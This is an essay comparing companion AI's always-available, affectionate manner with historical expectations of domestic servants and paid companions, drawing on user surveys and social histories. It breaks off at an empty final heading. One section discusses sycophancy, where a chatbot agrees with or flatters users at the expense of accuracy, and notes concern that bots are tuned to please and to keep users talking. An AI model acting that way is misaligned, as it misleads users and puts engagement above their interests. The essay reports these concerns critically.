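# Devotion in companion AI: its roots in domestic service and its effects on users

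## Companion AI and the norm of devotion

Companion AI is any conversational product that someone uses for an ongoing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Some of these products launched as companions, such as the app Replika in 2017. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants that people also confide in. Many of them answer at any hour, keep an affectionate tone when the user does not, and require little in return. Employers once expected much the same of live-in nannies, maids and paid companions.

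The norm of devotion is the expectation that whoever serves will always be available, show affection whatever the user does, be loyal, and have no competing needs. Scripted devotion is a machine's devoted behavior, which results from the product's training, instructions, and features.

In an invented exchange, a man has told his companion app that he would be back by nine. He opens it at 1:30 a.m. and types that he has had a foul day and it had better not start. Two seconds later, it replies that it is so glad he is home, that it has been thinking about him all evening, and that they can talk or just sit together for a while. He types that it is useless. It answers that it is here for him, whatever kind of night he has had.

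Constant availability is the plainest part of the norm in this scene, since the reply comes at once, in the middle of the night. The tone does not cool after two insults, which shows affection that does not depend on conduct. The companion shows loyalty by suggesting that its attention stayed on him all evening and will be on him tomorrow, with no rival and no thought of leaving. The line about thinking of him is probably untrue, but it still displays loyalty. The absence of competing needs is harder to see because it consists of things missing from the scene. Nobody waited up or has to be at work at seven, and nobody else in the room had a bad day.

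Companion AI is unusual because it offers, or appears to offer, constant availability, loyal affection, no needs of its own, and forgiveness without complaint. These qualities can exist separately. An all-night pharmacy is always available but has no affection for anyone. A dog is loyal and affectionate but needs walking. A good friend may forgive rudeness but mention the next morning that it hurt.

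Users pick out the same qualities when researchers ask what they like. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and on interviews with 30 of them. Users of both products valued what the paper calls "constant availability" and "inexhaustible tolerance". One man said that ChatGPT puts up with a curious person asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day, which no human could do. A woman whose disability keeps her at home said of her Replika, "It's probably not going to reject me." A divorced man had stopped looking for dates because, he said, people come with baggage, medical issues or a pet he is allergic to. In Elon University's US survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one respondent wrote that AI was "my only real buddy that won't betray me".

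These comments come from users attached to their chatbots. Manoli and colleagues recruited partly from online fan groups for the two chatbots, so the interviews are good evidence of what attached users value but poor evidence of how common the feeling is. Companion users also don't generally think of themselves as having a servant. When the researchers asked people to rank sixteen possible roles for their chatbot, Replika users put "friend" near the top, at an average rank of 4.0, and "servant" well down, at 11.5. ChatGPT users ranked "servant" higher, at 8.3. Observers draw the comparison with domestic service, and they need to argue for it.

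Companion AI products also sometimes depart from the norm of devotion. One woman in the same study asked her Replika whether it ought to advise her to delete the app if it loved her unconditionally. It replied that it wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. She could thus remove an expressed need that competed with her own, which an employer cannot do when a nanny wants a week off.

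*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that AI companions have no needs, vulnerabilities or desires of their own, but that their developers have a strong interest in keeping users engaged. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking. That interest is most likely the company's, which asks users for time, data and a subscription even though the character may ask for nothing.

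### Companion apps, general assistants and care machines

Many researchers use a narrower definition than the one above. Muldoon and Parke count only products that developers design to simulate an ongoing emotional relationship, and they exclude general-purpose models because different financial incentives shape them. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) makes a similar distinction, saying that makers of companions design for attachment, while makers of general assistants design at most for engagement. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, included availability in its definition, telling the 1,060 teenagers in its survey that AI companions are like digital friends "you can text or talk with whenever you want".

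The narrow definition suits questions about design and marketing but is less useful for questions about effects, because people form these relationships with whatever product is at hand. About a third of the 15 ChatGPT users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had come to use it as a confidant or counselor, often after a hard change in their lives. One had moved to a new city and knew nobody. Another first asked ChatGPT about his son's chronic illness and later began to confide in it. Conversely, about half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks such as writing or language practice.

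Romance follows the same pattern. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. For six of them, the AI was a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). The researchers set out to include such cases, so the study can't tell us how common they are, but it does show that people form romantic relationships with general assistants of different brands.

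A care machine is a robot or voice device whose makers intend it to comfort, remind or keep company with people who need care. Examples include Paro, a furry robot seal that nursing homes use with people who have dementia, and ElliQ, a talking tabletop device for older people who live alone. Only ElliQ is also companion AI, because it converses and Paro does not speak. Smart speakers are a borderline case. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that about a third of US adults have one. Most of them presumably want it for music and timers, though Chen and Hiniker cite earlier research in which users with disabilities came to regard Amazon's Alexa as a companion.

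### How many people use companion AI

Published estimates run from 4% to 33%, and much of the spread comes from the question and from whom the researchers asked.

Elon University classifies 27% of US adults who use the internet as companion users, meaning that they had used a large language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was the most common purpose, reported by 66% of the 1,000 companion users in the May 2026 survey. In the same group, 38% had used AI for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss feelings, 20% for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The 27% can therefore include people who used AI only for entertainment. About 5% of adult internet users turned to AI when lonely, and about 2% used it for romantic chat.

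Gottfried and colleagues asked more directly in a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, about half of whom used chatbots. Ten percent of all adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). That 4% is close to the 5% calculated from Elon's numbers, so the two surveys differ less than their headlines suggest. Both uses were much more common among younger adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, 20% used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

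The highest figure comes from a survey of young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had friends. Almost half of Australian users rated their relationship with the companion as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

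Figures for romance are the least certain. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure of 7% for companionship of any kind at nearly the same ages. Pew's lower figure is probably more reliable because its sample represents the whole adult population, though some people may not want to tell a pollster about a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

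The companion users in Elon's sample mostly used general assistants. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for talking with invented personas. Elon screened for users of large language models, citing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples, so it may have missed people who use only a companion app. For most of those it reached, the relationship is minor. 59% would rather talk with friends or family and 11% with AI, and 36% would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all.

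### Emotional labor

One of Elon's respondents wrote that AI does not care about her or him but is good at seeming to, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." The remark likens the chatbot to a worker whose job is to make someone feel cared for.

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild named this kind of work "emotional labor" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants at Delta Air Lines and of bill collectors. Emotional labor is managing the emotions one feels or displays, as part of a job, to produce a feeling in someone else. Flight attendants try to make passengers feel safe and welcome, and bill collectors try to make debtors feel afraid. Hochschild set three conditions for such jobs: the worker deals with the public face to face or by voice, has to produce an emotional state in another person, and has an employer who controls the worker's emotional conduct through training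 and supervision.

Hochschild's account starts from feeling rules, the shared standards for what a person ought to feel in a situation, how strongly and for how long. Mourners, for example, ought to be sad at a funeral. Service companies add their own rules, such as that a flight attendant ought not to be angry with a passenger who snaps at her. If she is angry anyway, she can comply in two ways. In surface acting, she changes her face, voice and words but stays angry. In deep acting, she works on the anger itself, so that the right display follows without pretense. Delta's trainers taught attendants to imagine the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests, and to think of a troublesome passenger as frightened or grieving. Hochschild's main concern was that workers who do this for years may burn out, feel like frauds, or lose track of which feelings are their own.

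Emotional display carries over to a machine, and so does its effect on the user. A companion product produces warm words, and the user feels better. In the Elon survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps when they are stressed or upset, and 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Feeling rules apply only as rules about what to express. The employer's control also carries over, since a company decides through training and written instructions how the character should respond to an insult.

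Strain on the worker, the center of Hochschild's book, cannot be assumed in companion AI. Surface acting and deep acting both presuppose a feeling that might conflict with the display, and nobody has established that language models have feelings. If they have none, a chatbot's warmth is not surface acting, because it conceals nothing. Strain cannot be ruled out for every future system, however. Muldoon and Parke write about emotional labor that passes to programmed companions unable to refuse or reciprocate. The term fits the service as the user receives it, but leaves open whether anyone is laboring.

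This difference matters in practice because a human servant's fatigue or hurt can show through the performance, which gives an employer who notices it a reason to hold back. The man who came home at half past one gets no such signal.

### Sycophancy, helpfulness and positive regard

Devotion often occurs with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose the man adds that he drove home after six drinks and was perfectly fine. A sycophantic reply congratulates him on knowing his limits, but a devoted reply can tell him that the companion loves him and that he could have killed somebody. Sycophancy also occurs without devotion, as when a coding assistant praises a bad design without showing affection. The two are hard to separate in companion products because agreeing is an easy way to seem loving. Muldoon and Parke report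 concern among users and ethicists that developers have tuned these products to please, and 35% of Elon's companion users said that their bot at times agrees with them too much.

Ordinary helpfulness is easier to separate from devotion. When the man asks for a short apology to a colleague he shouted at, the assistant writes a good one, and the help ends with the task. The assistant doesn't suggest that it missed him or will be waiting for him.

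The concept closest to devotion is unconditional positive regard, a term that the American psychologist Carl Rogers made central to his account of psychotherapy in the 1950s. The therapist accepts the client as a person without conditions, including the feelings the client is ashamed of. If a client arrives forty minutes late and swears at the therapist, the therapist stays warm, asks what is going on, and still ends the session on time. As with devotion, the warmth does not depend on how the other person behaves. But the therapist has other clients, a fee and a home to go to, can refuse abuse, and is working toward the client no longer needing therapy. Rogers also required the therapist to be genuine and to feel the acceptance, which a system without feelings could not do, however well it reproduced the effect.

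### Possible effects on users

Scripted devotion may change what users expect of other people. One of Elon's respondents described AI, endlessly patient and always polite, as "what people would be if they were more happy and adjusted". Someone who holds partners to that standard could expect more than any person can give, or could gain the confidence to wait for a partner who treats them well. Chen and Hiniker's participants described both effects.

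It may also produce dependence, meaning reliance that is hard to reduce, causes distress when interrupted, or crowds out other support. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users said they would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, but people might also miss something they like without depending on it.

Companion AI may also affect how users treat people, above all those whose paid work includes being pleasant, such as waiters, cleaners, nannies and home care aides. Muldoon and Parke argue that users who get used to accommodating, always attentive female characters may come to expect the same of women. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure the effect. A user might just as well be curt with software but courteous to the person who cleans the office. Most of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed said "please" and "thank you" to the chatbot.

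## What domestic servants were expected to feel and show

Domestic service employed more women in Victorian England than any other occupation. Davidoff (1974), in *Mastered for Life*, counts about 750,000 women and girls in residential service in 1851 and almost 1.4 million in 1891, when they made up 34% of all employed women. The typical middle-class family aimed to have two or three servants, while poorer households made do with one, often a teenager. Servants spent most of their time on coal, floors, meals and laundry. Employers also wanted them to be cheerful and attached to the family, and several household customs helped bring this about.

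### How households obtained devotion

Living in her employer's house made a servant much more available. The employer gave her food, a bed and a small cash wage. In return she was "entirely at the disposal of the master", in Davidoff's words, and often on call twenty-four hours a day. She had no journey home to mark the end of her working day. Early in the nineteenth century, she could have as little as one afternoon off a month.

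Living in also limited whom else a servant could care about. Some employers had a "no followers" rule, which barred suitors. In continental cities, the maids of an apartment block slept together on the top floor, where they had one another's company. When builders began to put up flats in London, they deliberately left this floor out because employers feared losing personal control over their servants. Employers also liked to hire girls straight from the country, who had seen fewer other ways to live.

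Employers objected to guests tipping servants, and to paying cash in place of meals, because a servant with her own money depended on them less. She usually needed a "character", a reference from her last employer, to change jobs, and English law did not oblige the employer to write one. A maid who showed her temper could therefore lose her job and struggle to find another.

In the older legal doctrine that Davidoff traces, a master protected his servants, as he did his wife and children, and dealt with the outside world for them in exchange for deference. At its most exaggerated, this deference meant that servants left the room backwards, worked in silence, never sat down in front of the family and never spoke first. Employers praised humility, meekness, loyalty and good temper. Davidoff asks whether this manner was a mask that servants dropped in private or whether many had come to believe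 in their own unworthiness, and answers that we do not know. Hochschild's distinction between surface and deep acting also concerns whether people feel what they show. Employers had little means of telling which kind of acting they were getting.

Many households also changed a servant's name to something easier to remember or more in keeping with her station. *For ever and ever*, Delap's (2011) study of servants, mothers and children in twentieth-century Britain, cites a 1970s interview with Mrs Wood-Hill, a Suffolk doctor's daughter. She said her mother had called each successive nursery nurse Kate, which was the mother's own name. Delap thinks the mother wanted to efface the nurses, disguise how briefly each one stayed, and make them stand-ins for herself. That is a lot to infer from one recollection, and the mother left no explanation.

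Employers were also encouraged to think of servants as family. Advice to British mistresses told them to regard servants as "foster-children". In the United States the usual phrase was "one of the family", and Carter Jackson (2017), in *She Was a Member of the Family*, examines what it meant for her grandmother, Ethel Phillips, who cleaned for the Clark family in Dearborn, Michigan, from 1955 to 1998. "She didn't work for us, she was a member of the family," the Clarks' daughter told Carter Jackson. The daughter's first question was what Ethel's last name had been. The Clarks knew her as Ethel Keeten. Keeten was the name of her first husband, who had deserted her and whom she could not afford to divorce for years. When her second husband, Edward Phillips, came to pick her up in the evening, the Clarks greeted him as Mr. Keeten, and he nodded and waved back.

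Carter Jackson grew up hearing about the Clarks' generosity to her grandmother, Phillips. As an adult, she learned that the fur coat they had given Phillips was a twenty-year-old hand-me-down, and that the trip to Florida was a week of work away from her husband and daughters. Carter Jackson does not doubt that the Clarks loved her grandmother, but she objects that the language of family concealed the terms of the job. An employer who thinks of a cleaner as a relative may never ask whether she has a pension, and Phillips worked until she was 79 because she had no retirement savings.

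### The lady's companion

Most servants supplied devotion along with housework, but the lady's companion supplied little besides devotion. She was typically a single or widowed gentlewoman without money, and a richer woman hired her for company. She could earn a living and remain respectable because she worked inside a private home. The 1871 census grouped companions with domestic servants and counted 2,901 of them. In *Compassion as Commodity*, Kaube (2024) warns that this count is unreliable because census takers classified such women inconsistently.

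A paid companion read aloud, made conversation, ran errands and went along on outings. Above all, she had to be present and sympathetic whenever her employer wanted her. There was no standard pay. Hoffer (2009), in a dissertation on paid companions in Victorian novels, points to two in Anthony Trollope's *The Eustace Diamonds*, one of whom receives seventy pounds a year plus room and board, while the other receives only room and board.

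The best first-hand account in Kaube's study is by a Miss Gwyn, who wrote in a family magazine in 1875 about her career as a companion. One mistress required her to sit at her side all day, gossiping or keeping silent while the older woman dozed, and never imagined that she might want time to herself. A later employer led a livelier life but had a "dislike to gloom and depression". While working for her, Gwyn learned that her own sister had died. She went out, laughed, sang and talked as before, and wept over her mourning by candlelight in her room. When she could no longer hide her grief, she had to leave. Mary Wollstonecraft, who had also worked as a companion, wrote in 1787 that a companion "must wear a cheerful face, or be dismissed."

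Hoffer argues that hiring a companion allowed a lady to receive sympathy without having to return any. Novelists showed that this arrangement could fail whether or not the companion was good at feigning sympathy. Trollope's Miss Macnulty cannot feign it, and she disappoints her employer. Becky Sharp, in William Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, feigns it expertly because she wants her employer's money. In Charles Dickens's *Nicholas Nickleby*, a companion looks pale the morning after a man has harassed her at the opera, and her mistress is more astonished, Dickens writes, than if a steam engine had broken down.

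These scenes are better evidence of what made Victorian readers uneasy about paid sympathy than of how companions lived. Kaube has the same reservation about fiction, and adds that for every case of abuse or neglect there was another of real fondness. The occupation eventually faded. A 1906 careers guide, quoted in Jot101's *Occupation* (2015), called a paid companion a "doubtful luxury" and said there was no general demand for companions because the modern unmarried woman chose her own friends.

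### Deference, maternalism and invisibility in Boston

The fullest study of what employers wanted from a servant's personality is *Between Women* (1985), by the American sociologist Judith Rollins. According to its publisher, Temple University Press, Rollins conducted forty in-depth interviews, twenty with white women who employed domestics and twenty with Black women who did the work. She also worked as a domestic for ten employers in greater Boston.

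*Relations on the Home Front* (Wilson and Russell, 1996) quotes an employer who told Rollins that she looked for reliability, honesty and niceness, and added, "The quality of the work is probably the least important thing." Rollins, who had spent months working as a cleaner, concluded that part of the job was "acting like the person the employer wanted her domestic to be". Sometimes the employer wanted a friend and sometimes a subordinate, and the worker had to tell which.

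Deference in these homes consisted of small, one-sided customs. The worker addressed her employer as "Mrs.", while even the children called the worker by her first name. Some workers had to use the back door or wear a uniform. A housekeeper also had to listen with sympathy to her employer's troubles, and she could not say that she was tired of them or that her own were worse. Confiding in a friend shows trust because it is risky. Wilson and Russell observe that an employer took no such risk with her housekeeper, who moved in such a different social world that nothing she heard could do any harm.

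Maternalism is the one-way relation in which an employer gives favors and protection and expects gratitude and deference. When an employer gives a worker old clothes, for example, the employer chooses the gift, and it is seldom the raise the worker would have chosen. The worker cannot easily refuse and has to say thank you, which confirms that the employer is kind and that the worker was in need. Ellen Samuel, a domestic worker whom Wilson and Russell quote, did not want "most of that junk" but took it as part of the job, because appearing grateful "makes them feel good". A British servant in Delap's study felt the same about the tablecloth her employers gave her when she married in 1969, which she said "was not real lace".

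A domestic worker had to be warm and attentive when her employer wanted company, but at other times the family could behave as though she wasn't in the room. According to Shiga's summary in *Polluted Narratives* (2022), Rollins found that Black domestic workers felt non-existent to both husband and wife.

*Examining Roles of Maids, Employers* (1985), a contemporary review in the *Los Angeles Times*, was unconvinced. It pointed out that the twenty employers had volunteered and were far from typical, since all were college-educated and most had a master's degree or a doctorate. The domestics made some tart comments but showed little rage, and several enjoyed their independence. Rollins's own employers were mostly easygoing. The review concluded that the outrages were in the past.

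These are fair limits on how widely the findings apply, but they are weaker objections to the argument itself, because maternalism works through kindness, and a considerate employer may receive more deference than a rude one. A worker's good humor is also weak evidence when good humor is part of what she is paid for. Wilson and Russell describe female employers who were stunned when a housekeeper quit without warning. The women said they had treated her so well and had thought of her as a friend.

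### Closeness as leverage

Most scholars, including Rollins, treated a close relationship as a means of control. Another American sociologist, Bonnie Thornton Dill, argued that it could also help the worker, since intimacy and the lack of a standard job description "may increase the employee's leverage in the relationship". A nanny whom the children love is harder to replace than a factory worker with a fixed task, and she can bargain over her duties because nobody has written them down.

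Pierrette Hondagneu-Sotelo's interviews in Los Angeles in the 1990s complicated both positions. In *Narrating the New World Domestic Order* (2006), she reports that maternalism had declined there, but that most of the Latina workers did not welcome the distance and wanted employers who talked with them. Women who combined housekeeping with child care felt this most strongly, and those who only cleaned felt it less.

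Many employers wanted their domestic workers to keep some distance. Karla Steinheimer, who often worked at home, had moved her desk from the baby's room to her own bedroom so that she could shut the door on her nanny, Filomina. Filomina was alone in the house all day and followed her about, talking. Steinheimer kept up some conversation because she needed to hear what the baby had eaten, but she resented how often the answer turned into talk about a cousin's friend's brother. Another employer, Jenna Proust, had four women working for her in shifts. She trusted one of them, Martha, completely, for example to know that a child on antibiotics should not have an allergy shot. Yet she was coming to prefer quieter women whom she trusted less, because Martha chatted about her diet "like a close friend".

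Hondagneu-Sotelo explains the mismatch by distinguishing personalism from maternalism. In personalism, employer and worker recognize each other as particular people, though their power is unequal. Marisela Ramirez, a nanny, said her ideal employer would ask about her family and what she had done in Mexico, and would be considerate of her time. Many of these women had left their own children behind and had not seen them for years. They spent the day singing to and feeding somebody else's child, and felt insulted when the parents treated them coldly.

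They were asking for recognition of the needs that the norm of devotion leaves out. A maternalist employer may be generous to a worker about whom she knows almost nothing, as the Clarks were. A personalist employer knows that the nanny has a son in Guatemala and a class on Tuesday evenings, and has to take some account of them. Hondagneu-Sotelo does not think this can make up for low pay or bad hours. The sociologist Mary Romero had recommended the usual alternative, a businesslike contract with little personal contact. Hondagneu-Sotelo thinks it can suit house cleaning but is harder to apply to child care, where an emotional connection is part of the job.

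The line between the two relations is less clear in practice. *Class Inequality among Third World Women Wage Earners* (Arnado, 2002) draws on interviews and focus groups with 31 maids and ten mistresses in a Philippine city. The mistresses brought their maids into the family, gave them presents and helped some through school, but also controlled their time, movements and relationships. The maids approved of this maternalism and preferred it, except where it became violent. Their approval counts against the idea that workers merely put up with closeness. It does not show that the arrangement was fair, because someone with no savings and no relatives nearby may well choose a controlling benefactor over an indifferent stranger. Arnado, who grew up with servants, came to believe that her family had exploited their loyalty by calling them family, though she was also sure that they had wanted to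 belong.

### Race and the faithful servant

American employers tied the expectation of devotion to race as well as sex. Glenn (1992) reports in *From Servitude to Service Work* that until the First World War, 90% of Black women in the South who worked outside agriculture were domestics. In El Paso, nearly half of the Mexican American women in the labor market were servants or laundresses. In California and Hawaii, most servants were at first Asian men, and Japanese women later took over the work. Glenn argues that these groups ended up in domestic work because they had fewer legal rights than white citizens and could not compete freely for other jobs. Branch and Wooten (2012) argue in *Suited for Service* that a racialized identity became central to household work, so that employers' idea of a good servant came to include her race.

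White southerners had a more flattering explanation, the myth of the faithful slave, in which enslaved people loved the families that owned them and served out of loyalty. Its most familiar character is the Mammy, a Black nurse devoted to the white children in her charge. *Figuring Women's Work*, a literary dissertation, places this "selfless caregiver" among several idealized figures, such as the accommodating "office wife", that made women's labor look like an expression of their character.

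The historian Micki McElya traces the myth of the faithful mammy through the twentieth century in *Clinging to Mammy* (2007). Its high point was a campaign by the United Daughters of the Confederacy, an association of white southern women, for a national monument to the faithful slave mammies of the South. The US Senate approved the monument in February 1923, a few months after a filibuster there stopped a federal anti-lynching bill. Black newspapers and organizations protested, and the monument bill died in the House of Representatives.

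The myth was useful to people who employed Black servants. An employer who believed that her servant worked out of love did not have to defend the low wage, and could take the servant's staying as proof that she was content. The myth also let an employer admire one Black woman without changing her opinion of other Black women. When the researcher Susan Tucker interviewed white women in the South for a book published in 1988, nearly all said their own servant was exceptional.

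Some of the affection may have been real. Tucker thought many of the employers' gifts were sincere attempts to express care, and Phillips kept photographs of the Clark children on her piano beside those of her own. Carter Jackson holds that racism and affection can coexist in a relationship without the people in it noticing. But an employer's belief that her servant loved her is poor evidence that the servant did. Carter Jackson also cites the journalist Howell Raines, who grew up in the segregated South and wrote that its dishonesty made every emotion suspect, since a Black person might have to feign the expected feeling to survive.

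### Where servants drew the line

Delap's study draws on interviews and memoirs from both servants and employers, and the servants it describes were less yielding than the ideal. Dora Holtom, a nanny born in 1914, came to love a child she raised for five years. The child once asked her mother to confirm that Nanny would always stay with them, and the mother said yes, of course. Holtom told them that "forever and ever and ever only happens in fairy stories darling."

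To please a child, the mother had promised away Holtom's future, apparently without realizing it. Holtom did realize it, but she found it hard to reply because she loved the child. When she left that job, she went home to look after her own mother and never visited the family again. Delap writes that Holtom felt her emotional commitment to employers and their children eroded her own choices in life.

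Other servants kept more emotional distance from the family's children. During the First World War the teenage Sonia Keppel wrote letters to the family butler that began "Darling Mr Rolfe" and ended "Your loving Sonia". He replied that she was getting a big girl now and must call him Rolfe and stop signing herself that way. Ursula Holden, a child in the 1920s, remembered her nanny and nursery maid helpless with laughter at each other's jokes, but wrote that "Nanny never smiled for me." Delap suggests that the nanny withheld her smile as a refusal of emotional labor.

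Davidoff describes less polite methods, such as sulking, mishearing orders and being slow to answer bells. Servants also left for other households for no reason their employers could see, and employers complained constantly of this restlessness. Loyalty could disappear when nobody could enforce it. In the 1820s the religious writer Hannah More, old and bedridden, lay upstairs while her large staff enjoyed themselves at her expense, and in one year she overspent her income by £300.

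Even a servant who gave affection freely could tire of giving it. The social reformer Beatrice Webb, born in 1858, wrote of her childhood nurse, Martha, who married fairly late. Webb thought Martha probably married because she was weary of "continuously giving and never receiving solicitous affection". Delap notes that it was unusual for people who received such affection to see this.

Violet Markham, born in 1872 to an upper-class family, was more typical. She looked back fondly on the "faithful souls" who had credited her with virtues that existed only in their imagination. Delap calls such memories nostalgic fantasies. She thinks servants' love was rarely unconditional, and that children had to make themselves lovable to keep it. If she is right, the comparison between companion AI and domestic service needs some care, because a companion that never tires of its user resembles the nanny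 these children later wished for more than the women who did the job, who had tempers, parents of their own and a date in mind for leaving.

### What being served did to the served

Webb wrote that growing up with servants gave her a "consciousness of superior power". She realized she belonged to "a class of persons who habitually gave orders" and rarely carried out anyone else's. Her mother gave orders from her boudoir that had to be obeyed at once. Children learned this sense of superiority early. When Holtom told an eleven-year-old in her care to wash before a meal, he replied that one day he would be Lord Allendale and nobody would tell him whether to wash. Holtom said that right now she was "telling you or asking you" to go, and her hesitation between the two verbs shows how little authority she had.

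Children who loved a servant could still come to despise her. The poet Robert Graves recalled in *Goodbye to All That* (1929) that his nanny "meant more to us than our mother". At about twelve he began to despise her because she by then had less education than he did, he could trip her up and bruise her, and she went to a Baptist chapel. Delap considers this representative of many upper- and middle-class children, whose attachment faded once they understood the social hierarchy. Holden remembered that at boarding school in the 1930s, the girls voted on which maid they would least like to kiss, then trapped that maid in a passage, where Holden kissed her to cheers.

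Glenn argues that when a Latina or Black maid picks up after white children in a modern household, the children learn that some people exist mainly to do the work that whites do not want. The claim is plausible and fits Webb's account, but Glenn did not study the children.

The memoirs have a similar weakness as evidence of causes. Webb and Graves had servants, but they also had rich or well-connected parents and lived in a society that ranked people openly. They could have learned contempt at school or from family conversation. Nobody compared them with children of the same class who grew up without servants, and there were few such children. Memoirs also cannot show how common the feelings were. Davidoff warns that the surviving written evidence comes overwhelmingly from the most articulate people on the employers' side. Interviews such as Holtom's correct this imbalance a little, but they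 too depend on memory decades later.

Memoirists also write for effect, and Delap suspects that Graves meant his sentence about the nanny to sound brutal. She compares it with his diary. Margaret Russell, a nanny to the Graves family, still wrote to him and his relatives years after she had left and become a mother. In 1935 she stayed with him in London. His diary from those years records that she gave him a fountain pen and he gave her five pounds, and during her visit they went to the cinema.

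## From servants to machines

Several scholars hold that companion AI inherited its manner from domestic service, by way of household appliances, voice assistants and stories about robots. A resemblance between the two is not enough to show this. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because both need to swim fast, and maids and chatbots might both seem devoted simply because people who pay for company tend to want the same things.

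### Appliances as replacement servants

Manufacturers early on compared machines with servants. American Heritage's *Less Work For Mother?* (2025) recounts that General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it didn't quit, get drunk or demand higher wages. The company was offering a servant that couldn't set limits, but it didn't promise affection.

Many people expected machines to end domestic service. *Never Obsolete* (2023), a history of paid household work in the United States, follows this forecast from the 1920s to the 1960s. In 1923 Sarah Green of the National Women's Trade Union League told an international meeting that American women had only to "turn on the electricity". In the early 1970s the sociologist Lewis Coser wrote that the traditional employing family "greedily" tried to absorb a servant's whole personality. He thought the servant's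 role was disappearing, and that specialists such as caterers and dog walkers would take over the tasks without being absorbed in this way.

The occupation shrank in the United States but did not disappear. In Los Angeles, the number of domestic workers began to rise again in the 1980s. The International Labour Organization counted 75.6 million domestic workers worldwide in 2021. Sociologists found that income inequality helped explain the amount of paid household work, both in American cities and across 74 countries. Families seem to have kept hiring people wherever labor was cheap, regardless of what machines they owned.

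In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked who took over the work when American middle-class families lost their servants. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. Illustrators in women's magazines usually drew servants doing the housework before the First World War, but by the end of the 1920s they drew the housewife doing it herself.

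The housewife's new appliances made single tasks easier without shortening her working week. A study from just after the Second World War found that farm housewives spent about 61 hours a week on housework and women in large cities about 81, though city homes were more likely to have modern equipment. According to American Heritage, the average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Cowan's explanation is that standards rose: families changed their sheets and underwear more often, and mothers weighed babies daily and drove children to dancing lessons. She thought this likely but said she couldn't prove it, because people rarely think such habits worth writing down. The economist Nezih Guner stresses how much time household equipment saves. He and Cowan can both be right, since a washing machine saves hours on each load and a family can use those hours to wash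 more loads.

Cowan also found a change in how the magazines presented the meaning of housework, which is more relevant to companion AI. Before the war, they treated housework without a servant as a trial to endure until the family found a new one. Afterwards, they treated it as an expression of love. Changing a diaper became a way to build the baby's sense of security, which a mother could hardly leave to a maid. Cowan later acknowledged that some of the guilt in these magazines may have come from new advertising techniques rather than from readers.

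If Cowan is right, the maid's tasks went to the housewife, who now had to do them lovingly, while appliances took over some of the effort. Devotion would then not have passed directly from maid to machine, and a machine's loving manner could come as much from the housewife as from the maid.

### Butlers, voice assistants and Jibo

Computer designers sometimes named a servant as their model. *The Rationalization of Leisure* (Weinberg, 2019) collects examples from seven decades of marketing and design. In 1957 a writer in *Mechanix Illustrated*, a magazine for male hobbyists, promised readers robot "slaves" by 1965. Manufacturers sold vacuum cleaners called Daisy and Betty Anne. Nicholas Negroponte, a pioneer of interface design, wrote that the best metaphor he could think of for an interface was "a well-trained English butler", who recognizes callers, knows when to interrupt and may tell a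 white lie for his employer. The search engine Ask Jeeves, launched in 1996, used a fictional valet as its mascot. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, later recommended digital assistants for people who couldn't afford human ones.

Negroponte's remark is about the strongest evidence of inheritance one could expect, because a designer is saying what he is copying. But he was copying a butler's competence and discretion, such as screening calls, rather than any longing for his employer. Weinberg also disclaims any direct causal link between household appliances and later personalized software.

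Apple's assistant Siri combined deference with a female voice and cheeky jokes. When a user asked what the film *Inception* was about, Siri said it was about dreaming about dreaming, and claimed to have fallen asleep. Weinberg thinks such jokes don't make Siri less subservient, which seems right, since it still carries out the next request.

In 2014 a crowdfunding campaign offered "the world's first family robot", a squat white device called Jibo with a round, tilting head. *The Automated Heart* (Hester, 2024) describes its advertisement scene by scene. The narrator presents a house, a car and a toothbrush as things, a family portrait as what matters, and Jibo as "somewhere in between". Jibo takes the photographs at a teenager's birthday party so that the mother can be in them. It keeps Grandma company while she bakes, reads *The Three Little Pigs* to a little girl, and orders takeout for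 a grown son after a long day at work. After clips of famous film and television robots, the narrator calls Jibo "one of the family". The girl strokes its face and says goodnight, and it blinks a heart at her.

American employers had used the same phrase about their maids. People also say it about dogs, so the phrase alone can't show where Jibo's makers got the idea. The robot that reached customers in 2017, at about $900, lacked most of the promised help, including ordering food and reading bedtime stories. Some owners still loved it for its company and mourned when its servers shut down.

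### The case for inheritance

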